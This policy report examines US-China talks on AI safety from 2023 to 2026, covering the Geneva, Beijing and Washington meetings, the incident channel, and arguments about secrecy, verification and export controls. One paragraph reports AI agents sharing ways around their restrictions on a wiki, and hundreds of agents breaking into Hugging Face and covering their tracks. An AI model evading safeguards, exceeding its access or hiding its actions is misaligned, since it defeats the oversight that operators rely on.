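# State secrecy and central control as obstacles to US-China talks on AI safety

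## The talks so far and what each side must be able to do in them

In US-China talks on AI safety, the two governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Officials and scholars in both countries have named dangers that include models that help terrorists or criminals attack computer networks, models that escape their operators' control, and weapons that act without a human decision. The governments first met on the subject in 2024, dropped it for two years and resumed in 2026. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

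American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the technology. In China, the Communist Party under Xi Jinping makes the final decisions, which this report calls central control. The Chinese state also decides how much outsiders may learn. In the United States, private companies own the models, and the president shares power over those companies with Congress, the courts and the fifty states. People who follow the talks disagree about which of these facts is the biggest obstacle to an agreement, or whether the obstacle is something else.

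### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to open talks between their governments on the risks of advanced AI. They said little in public about what the talks would cover.

Officials then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced little, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a retrospective newsletter post. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation, and White House security staff and diplomats led the American one. The two sides issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement, and agreed on no project or rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Each side also raised a complaint that a meeting on AI risk could not settle. The Americans objected to the misuse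 of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips. They also did not agree on who should write global rules. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the American side did not endorse that and spoke more loosely of building consensus.

Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi made the only substantive promise of this first period. By the White House's account, they agreed that humans, not AI, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally stated the principle. The promise is narrow. It does not cover commercial models or the companies that make them, and neither government agreed to show the other how its nuclear command works. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously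 optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion from May 2026, includes a proposal by Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, discussion of AI safety lapsed. Washington and Beijing kept negotiating about AI, but mostly about chips and computing power.

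### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, participants or dates.

The American record of the same summit is more scattered. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, opens in general terms, with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in which each country treats the other fairly and reciprocates. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had not formally announced the AI dialogue when Guo spoke, and confirmation came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and added that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing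 with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He also said that all of American AI companies' safety work with the government had been voluntary.

Bessent's aim of stopping proliferation was narrower than some of the language from the Chinese side. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of the need to "check brakes before setting off". The brakes remark suggests testing before release, though it was a metaphor and falls short of a negotiating position.

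Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they came after about eighteen. Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July. By then, according to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were due to top the agenda of Xi's return visit in September. Each public heard that its own side was negotiating from strength. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, while Trump had told Fox News in May that the United States was leading "by a lot".

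The exchange took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks, and China's Commerce Ministry confirmed it four days later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesman called it the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, a series of meetings then in its eighth round. It was the first only under this mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. The spokesman listed the trade topics at some length and gave AI one sentence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, also described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive.

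More is known about what the Americans wanted. Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American delegation proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). No published account gives China's reply at the talks, but China in effect replied at the summit a few days later.

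Adding AI to the trade talks was practical because those talks already had senior leaders, staff and a calendar. But it also ties AI to a separate bargain over tariffs and farm goods, whose truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

### The two September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday night, and the Chinese State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own list of outcomes on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. The passages match almost clause for clause, which suggests that officials worked from a common draft.

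| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese passage uses "AI", as does Xinhua's bulletin on the outcome, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

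The mismatch probably matters little today, but it could matter later. AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability, while "AI" also covers ordinary models. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could therefore claim that it was not an "SI incident". Nobody has made that argument, but neither text contains a definition that would rule it out, and as Stan points out, the White House did not explain what would count as an incident.

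The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller still. An October meeting would have satisfied the American wording and missed the Chinese one.

The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing. According to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi used the visit to urge safeguards that keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

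Officials on both sides then described limits on the dialogue's role. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A reporter in Beijing asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026), that China wanted to continue it and that the United Nations should remain the main channel. The two sides still disagreed as they had in Geneva.

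Bessent gave more details of the agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he also mentioned the incident channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, lists the same items.

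Only the channel appears in both governments' September texts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list pre-release testing or human command as areas of work. The two items are therefore American expectations, but their omission does not mean China has refused them. Xie had talked about checking the brakes, and Xi repeatedly raises human control.

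### Whether the November exchange took place

No public record up to 28 November 2026 shows that the officials met, and none gives the name of a delegation head, an agenda or a summary of results. They may still have met without announcing it.

The statements on record describe the exchange as still to come. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue take place") reports that on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, advised the reporter to ask the competent Chinese department, without naming it. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that the governments had still announced no date. A week later, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI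 dialogue: what to discuss next"), with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but observes that it starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to talk next about what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the margins of that year's APEC summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, but neither government has said whether the meeting counted as the promised exchange. Xi urged Washington and Beijing to coordinate on the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects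 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reported.

The trip produced one new promise, according to the American side. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first wording would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second is much narrower and might not. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

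The leaders are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Disclosing, committing and checking

Suppose the two governments take up the subject that Bessent and Abiri both raise, and each promises that no company on its territory will release a frontier model before someone has tested it for dangerous abilities. This testing is called model evaluation. The promise would require each government to do three separate things.

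A government that promised to test AI models would have to disclose to the other side which models the promise covers, what the tests look for, and perhaps what they found. Disclosure is a single act of sharing particular facts, whereas transparency is how much a state or company lets outsiders learn in general. The government would also have to commit, which means making a promise about future conduct that its own companies and later officials will follow. Finally, it would have to accept verification, which means the other side has some way to check that the tests happen without relying on the government's word.

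A government can do one of these things and fail at another. It might publish excellent test methods but never require companies to use them. It might make a firm promise but reveal nothing, as both governments did in Lima. It might also allow verification with very little disclosure, by letting an inspector confirm that a test took place while keeping the result secret.

Most of the measures the two sides have discussed in 2026 involve disclosure. Incident alerts and exchanges of best practices both disclose information, but best practices are easier to share because a method reveals less than a result. The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding are commitments. The sentences on AI in the September texts do not provide for any checking.

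The Chinese state has wide power to learn what its companies are doing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, algorithms and generative AI services, can demand information from developers. Officials then decide whether to share that information with a foreign government or the Chinese public. They work under secrecy laws, the press is censored, and no independent court or newspaper can force them to disclose it.

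American officials have a different difficulty, because private laboratories hold the knowledge and the government depends on their consent for much of what it learns. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. American officials cannot tell Beijing about a failed test that the developer never reported to them. But companies, researchers, journalists and plaintiffs make a good deal public without asking officials for permission, and Chinese readers can study it as easily as anyone else. Companies still keep trade secrets, and the government can classify what its own testers find.

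China's leaders need fewer approvals to commit to an agreement. Once the party leadership has decided that companies must test their models, ministries can pass the order down, and no opposition party or independent court can block it. The leadership can suspend the order just as easily. An American president can quickly promise testing, but needs authority from an existing law, or a new one from Congress, to hold private companies to it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Companies may sue, states may write their own rules, and the next president may withdraw. But a testing requirement passed into US law would be harder to abandon quietly than a Chinese order, because courts could enforce it and repealing it would take another vote.

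There was little sign of either kind of machinery in Shenzhen. Ng reports that during the opening pleasantries Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was meant warmly, but a commitment on those terms lasts only while both men are in office.

Verifying the testing promise would be awkward for everyone. A foreign expert who wanted to confirm that a Chinese company had tested its model would need the state's permission. If senior enough officials approved, the company would have little choice but to open its files. Otherwise, the expert would find few independent sources to compare with the official account. Permission would also depend on who designed the check. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who does not speak for the government, wrote in May that China should exchange evaluation methods and incident reports on a mutual basis,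 but would not accept being "folded passively" into review frameworks defined by the United States alone.

No American official has comparable power to give outsiders access to a laboratory. A president who wanted to let Chinese experts examine one in San Francisco would need the company's consent or a legal basis for compelling access, and would face security officials worried about theft. But a Chinese official who doubted an American report on testing could also consult the company's publications, court filings, testimony to Congress, and former employees' statements to the press. None of these would prove that a particular test took place, and some exist only because a company chose to publish.

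## The case that Chinese secrecy and party control are the main obstacle

Many American sceptics of the talks see China's political system as the main obstacle. They argue that even if China signed a sensible agreement on AI safety, outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping its word. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Semafor after the Beijing summit that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Andrew Harding (2026) advised US officials to doubt that guardrails they could not enforce or verify would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior".

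Bessent, who heads the American delegation, shares some of this distrust. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that favours the talks, he rejected a pause in AI development on 8 September, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Why a Chinese promise would be hard to check

The sceptics start from the party's position above the courts and regulators. An American company that ignores a testing law can end up in court, while a Chinese company has little to fear if senior party officials approve. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, put this more bluntly than most, writing that Beijing expects Americans to obey any AI treaty, while party members "will ensure that such regulations are not obeyed in China". They support this by comparing China with Germany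 under the Versailles Treaty and with the Soviet Union, but cite no case of a Chinese company breaking an AI rule with official help.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, makes the milder claim that regulators in China can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law consistently. But it describes an exception, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites in China and works with agencies inside party-led ministries. Regulators who answer to the party can therefore take part in a working inspection system, provided the leadership has agreed to it.

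Chinese companies are in a similar position. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in June that the party's national security laws bind Chinese companies wherever they operate (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He was defending limits on chip sales, but sceptics can use the same point to argue that a Chinese executive who found a dangerous flaw in a model could not safely tell Washington about it against the state's wishes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, also warns that the party's goals for AI severely constrain companies and scientists.

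Sceptics add that civilian and military AI overlap in China. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that American chips sold to China would strengthen its nuclear forces, cyber operations and drones. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith told a Senate committee about a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military had bought servers from Super Micro, an American company. If the same machines and engineers serve both purposes, Beijing has a reason to keep foreign inspectors out of commercial laboratories, and a developer could move forbidden work to a military site. However, neither witness was discussing US-China talks on AI safety, and American AI companies also work for the Pentagon.

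### Whether American breaches would leak

The two governments could make the testing promise and then each let a domestic company skip the test. Sceptics expect that the American breach would become public, because an employee could go to a newspaper, a congressional committee or a lawyer. Dodge and Hochberg go further and say that American institutions ruled out cheating altogether during the Cold War.

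A Chinese employee has no free press to go to and no reliable whistleblower protection, so Washington would have to discover any breach of an agreement itself. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, doubts that it could. He writes in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that the party dismantled much of the American spy network in China, starting about fifteen years ago, which left Washington "at a severe disadvantage".

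Two accidents in 2026 give some support to the claim about American leaks, although Imran Khalid draws a different lesson from them in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). He reports that OpenAI's AI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German software wiki in the spring, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and covered their tracks. Khalid stresses that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved. A sceptic would answer that a similar Chinese accident might never have become public.

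Counting known accidents cannot settle that disagreement, because a short list from China could mean that few accidents happened or that officials hid them well. The two cases are also an easy test of American openness, since both happened on other people's computers, where outsiders could notice. Outsiders would have no similar way to notice if a company quietly skipped a test. Speed also matters, and the press report that Khalid cites for the wiki episode dates from September, months after the posts, which would be far too late for an emergency warning.

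### What Beijing might gain from talking

Some sceptics think even unproductive talks would help China. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who favours talks, summarised their case in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They argue that China has little reason to give anything up, and that long negotiations delay changes it dislikes, such as tighter chip controls. The two sides may also agree on words they understand differently. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he could mean protecting users or protecting the state and its domestic industry from foreign threats. Kimmel calls these "fair points" but thinks the two countries could still cooperate on risks that threaten both. He adds that either government might want a dialogue for show.

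The delays of summer 2026 are consistent with the sceptics' suspicion but don't prove it, because a disorganised American side could also have caused them. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials had wanted a joint working group of technically trained officials with authority to negotiate, and at least one dedicated round of talks before Xi's visit. They got a place on the agenda of a trade meeting instead.

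The best evidence that Beijing would use talks to seek chips comes from the 2024 talks in Geneva. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. *MAD problem*, a 2026 article, reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls.

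Other accounts are less stark. According to the American summary, quoted in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the two sides discussed their approaches to AI safety and risk management. Geopolitechs adds that China's science and industry ministries and the CAC took part in a supporting role. The Chinese delegation clearly pressed hard on chips, but it is uncertain whether it refused to talk about anything else, since neither side has published a record of the meeting.

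The evidence about access to American models is weaker. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that the company's chief executive refused. But the think tank approached a company, outside any government talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept that such access might help Chinese institutions defend their own systems.

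In Congress, much of the fear about chips is directed at Trump. A week before the September summit, Moolenaar wrote to him demanding stronger efforts to keep American AI technology from China, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). Democrats made similar demands. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii led House colleagues in a letter opposing any concession on advanced chips, according to Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America's AI advantage* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A member of Congress could fear a bad deal on chips even if China published everything.

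### Hiding a breach and reversing a promise

Sceptics often conflate the accusation that China hides what it does with the accusation that its leaders can reverse any promise at will. Durns makes the first accusation, writing that China has "routinely lied" about its arsenal, COVID-19 and its carbon emissions. Force Distance Times (2024) likewise called China a "bad-faith actor" and accused it of withholding early information about the virus. To support the first accusation, a sceptic needs cases in which officials knew something, concealed it, and were later found out.

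Moolenaar's complaint is closer to the second. Speaking about a one-year Chinese trade commitment at a conference held by Kharon, a risk-research company, he said of China that "they don't live up to their commitments". Harding points to slow soybean purchases after the May summit. Neither failure depends on secrecy, since outsiders can count soybean shipments. The relevant evidence is how often China has broken its promises, and whether it has done so more often than governments with independent courts and legislatures.

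Two older treaties described in *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, show the difference. Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and began building warships without limits. Everyone knew it had left, but the other navies had spent years planning around the old restrictions. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

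Inspectors might have caught the Soviet programme, but they could not have kept Japan in the naval treaty. A partner worried about open withdrawal needs something else, such as a long notice period or a heavy penalty for leaving. Better verification would help a great deal if the main problem with China is concealment, but it would only give earlier warning if the problem is reversal.

### Sceptics who would still talk

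Dodge and Hochberg oppose any AI agreement with Beijing. They would restrict its access to chips and manufacturing tools as broadly as possible and develop American AI as fast as possible. Durns rejects an "armistice" on similar grounds. The R Street Institute supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but no signed agreement. It fears that friendly dialogue will gradually lead to limits that only the United States obeys.

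McGuire would also support talks, but only on safety, with export controls kept off the agenda and tightened at the same time. Before the May summit, he put the American lead at eight months and thought that closing the gaps in the controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would see American models as a serious threat and accept modest limits on both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) partly agrees. It calls scepticism after Geneva appropriate and rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, but supports talks.

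According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA Group, objects that public pressure of this sort will make technical conversation harder. McGuire's argument also contains a tension. He says that an agreement made today would be "impossible to verify", yet expects that a weaker China would comply for fear of detection by superior American models. He does not explain how a better model would reveal that a laboratory in Hangzhou had skipped a test. And if a longer American lead would bring China to negotiate honestly, then the obstacle to an agreement now is the balance of power rather than China's political system.

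The sceptics also disagree about what Beijing wants. Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly prefers international arms control for AI because it plans to cheat while its rivals slow down. McGuire says Beijing distrusts arms control and will probably refuse any serious limit. An eager Chinese offer to sign an agreement should therefore make Washington suspicious if Dodge and Hochberg are right, but would be a surprising and hopeful change if McGuire is.

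Congress is also divided. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told Semafor he was open to a dialogue but needed to see details. He has also sponsored a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach. Seventeen senators went further and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

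Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China to rate the chance of progress on twelve possible topics. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial talks and AI safety work were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and comes largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The officials' pessimism may also have little to do with secrecy, since Kimmel recalls that political crises ended many earlier dialogues.

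### The Soviet precedent

Party rule and secrecy do not always make agreements useless. The Soviet Communist Party also controlled the courts and censored the press, yet Moscow signed several arms agreements with the United States and kept some of them. McGuire himself cites the 1963 agreements on a hotline and on limiting nuclear tests. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed whole classes of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that the United States and China should now strike an agreement on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did on nuclear weapons.

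Dodge and Hochberg answer that the Soviet record was "extremely poor". The germ-weapons programme is a grave example, but the treaty it violated had no inspection system. The programme is good evidence of what a closed state may do without inspections, but weaker evidence about agreements that include them.

McGuire answers that nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare to motivate them. Some of them may also see the Soviet example as a warning. Mark Beall, who favours a deal, recalls in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that when he mentioned the superpowers' nuclear cooperation to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, but McGuire finds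 the same view among Chinese military strategists.

The sceptics' best answer is that AI is harder to count than weapons. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but R Street Institute points out that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage, and that a research programme obeying a treaty looks the same as one breaking it. This problem comes from the technology, so a Chinese inspector in California would face it too. Secrecy makes it worse, because a government with little to count depends more on insiders who are willing to speak, and they take a much greater risk in China. The difficulty applies mainly to limits on what companies may build. An emergency line doesn't require counting anything, and R Street Institute offers the old Moscow hotline as an example of what the talks could usefully produce.

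## The Chinese case that American power and policy are the main obstacle

Chinese officials and scholars mostly see American policy as the main obstacle. They argue that the United States invites China to discuss shared dangers while trying to hold back Chinese AI. On this view, China has reason to fear that anything it reveals will help the United States write the next round of sanctions. If they are right, China's caution should ease once American policy changes.

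### Xiao Qian's argument

Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The centre has held fourteen rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. It also does research for Chinese ministries, so she is close to officials, but she does not speak for them.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects five essays from the centre's AI project. According to one, Washington increasingly treats AI as a contest with China, which makes cooperation on safety politically difficult when both countries most need it.

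Xiao (2026) developed the argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* on 3 September, less than three weeks before the New York talks. She first pointed to signs of agreement. Trump had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and Xi had devoted one of the four parts of a July speech in Shanghai to AI safety. Experts from both countries had already discussed many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. She concluded that the main obstacles were political. American officials said they wanted to talk about shared risks, but they also treated Chinese frontier models as a strategic threat and kept adding sanctions and export controls.

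She proposes two modest remedies. Neither government should announce new restrictions just before a round of talks, and researchers should be able to attend technical meetings without worrying that doing so will make later travel harder or hurt their employers.

Xiao also places some blame on China. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao counts this as part of the same cycle of retaliation. She complains that Beijing has "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue, and so has let the Americans propose many of the topics. American pressure does not explain that omission very well, because a list of topics would expose no Chinese weakness.

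### Why a weaker state shows less

Chinese arms control writers made a similar argument about weapons long before the AI talks. They argued that a strong state can frighten its enemies by displaying its forces, but a weak state that does so shows them where to strike. Teng (2012) argued in *Strategic Transparency* that China would cancel the deterrent effect of its small nuclear arsenal by publishing the details. In the article, written for the state magazine Beijing Review, he retells a story from a classic Chinese novel in which a commander convinces a stronger enemy that his empty fortress is full of ambushes.

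On this reasoning, a weaker country should explain its intentions before it discloses how many weapons it has, and should reveal more only as trust grows. After its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Teng thinks the number of Chinese bombs matters little given that promise. In *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, Zhou (2013), then a fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, wrote that transparency "only comes as a result of trust".

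The government's position has barely changed. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful in practice at present, and that each country should decide for itself what else to reveal.

Wu Riqiang explains the nuclear reasoning in a book from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The United States and Russia could give each other the coordinates of their missile bases because their arsenals were large and roughly equal. Britain and France could publish numbers because each always kept a quiet submarine on patrol. In the mid-2010s, when Wu wrote, China had at most about 300 warheads, usually kept its land-based missiles off alert, and could not build quiet submarines. An enemy might hope to destroy the whole force in one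 attack, so China relied on keeping that enemy unsure about its arsenal.

Wu therefore argues that China should hide information that would help an enemy plan a strike, such as exact numbers, storage sites and the accuracy of missiles. Revealing the rough size of the arsenal, the names of new missiles and news of flight tests would not help an attacker, and could even strengthen deterrence.

His best evidence for putting trust first comes from the 1980s and 1990s. China then let Americans visit almost all of its nuclear weapons laboratories, knowing that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. In 1999 the Cox Report, from the US Congress, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China denied it, the exchanges stopped, and American attempts to revive them failed.

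Western analysts usually want the order reversed, with capabilities before intentions, because a government can change its intentions, or lie about them, much faster than it can build an arsenal. This argument is weaker for AI, where a laboratory's capabilities can change within months.

The doctrine also implies that China should become more open as it grows stronger, and Zhou predicted as much. The results are mixed. China has shown more of its weapons as it has grown stronger, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found Chinese strategists warming to public displays of strength as a deterrent. But the nuclear section of the 2025 white paper still gives no warhead count, although forecasters expect the arsenal to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Semafor cites the nuclear expert Tong Zhao's observation that many top Chinese officials and experts are themselves uninformed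 about the government's nuclear strategy. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*, Beijing has avoided serious negotiations by demanding that the largest nuclear powers disarm first.

### From warheads to chips

Applying the doctrine to AI takes some inference, since the Tsinghua essays discuss transparency mainly in connection with weapons. But in one of them, Qi Haotian of Peking University links AI directly to secrecy, writing that it could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which would give the weaker side even more reason to hide them.

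China's weak point in commercial models is computing power. Washington has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019 and Nvidia's best AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by smuggling chips and by training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Asia Times (2026).

If a Chinese developer told an American evaluator how it had trained a model, on which chips and where, the US government would learn how well its export controls were working and which gaps to close. An American official could fairly answer that China has no right to protection for smugglers. But American policy would still be part of the developer's reason to withhold this information.

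How weak China is depends on the measure. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford figures that put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March. But American private investment in AI was roughly 23 times China's. China can therefore claim weakness in chips and money more convincingly than in models. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models, which fits poorly with a doctrine of hiding capabilities.

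### The disputes of 2026

Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which is unusually strong at cyberattack. The company gave it only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

The Chinese think tank's request for access, which Anthropic refused, came later that month at an unofficial meeting in Singapore. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that the request alarmed the White House's National Security Council. American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it. They seem to have seen the request as an attempt to obtain a weapon, though a Chinese bank could just as easily see Anthropic's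 response as a refusal to let it repair its own software.

Those were a company's decisions, but in June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop offering Mythos and another model, Fable 5, to anyone who was not a US national (Fortune, 2026). This export-control order is weak evidence of a plan against China, since it also shut out citizens of allied countries. According to Fortune, it might even help Chinese laboratories by pushing customers towards models they could download freely. But it showed that Washington was willing to decide which foreigners could use the most capable models.

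The dispute over distillation lasted longer. A developer distils a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the first formal White House accusation on 23 April, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, and American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry then gave its first direct answer, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true, but the more common the practice is,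 the harder it is to believe that no Chinese company has tried it on an American model.

On 8 September three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

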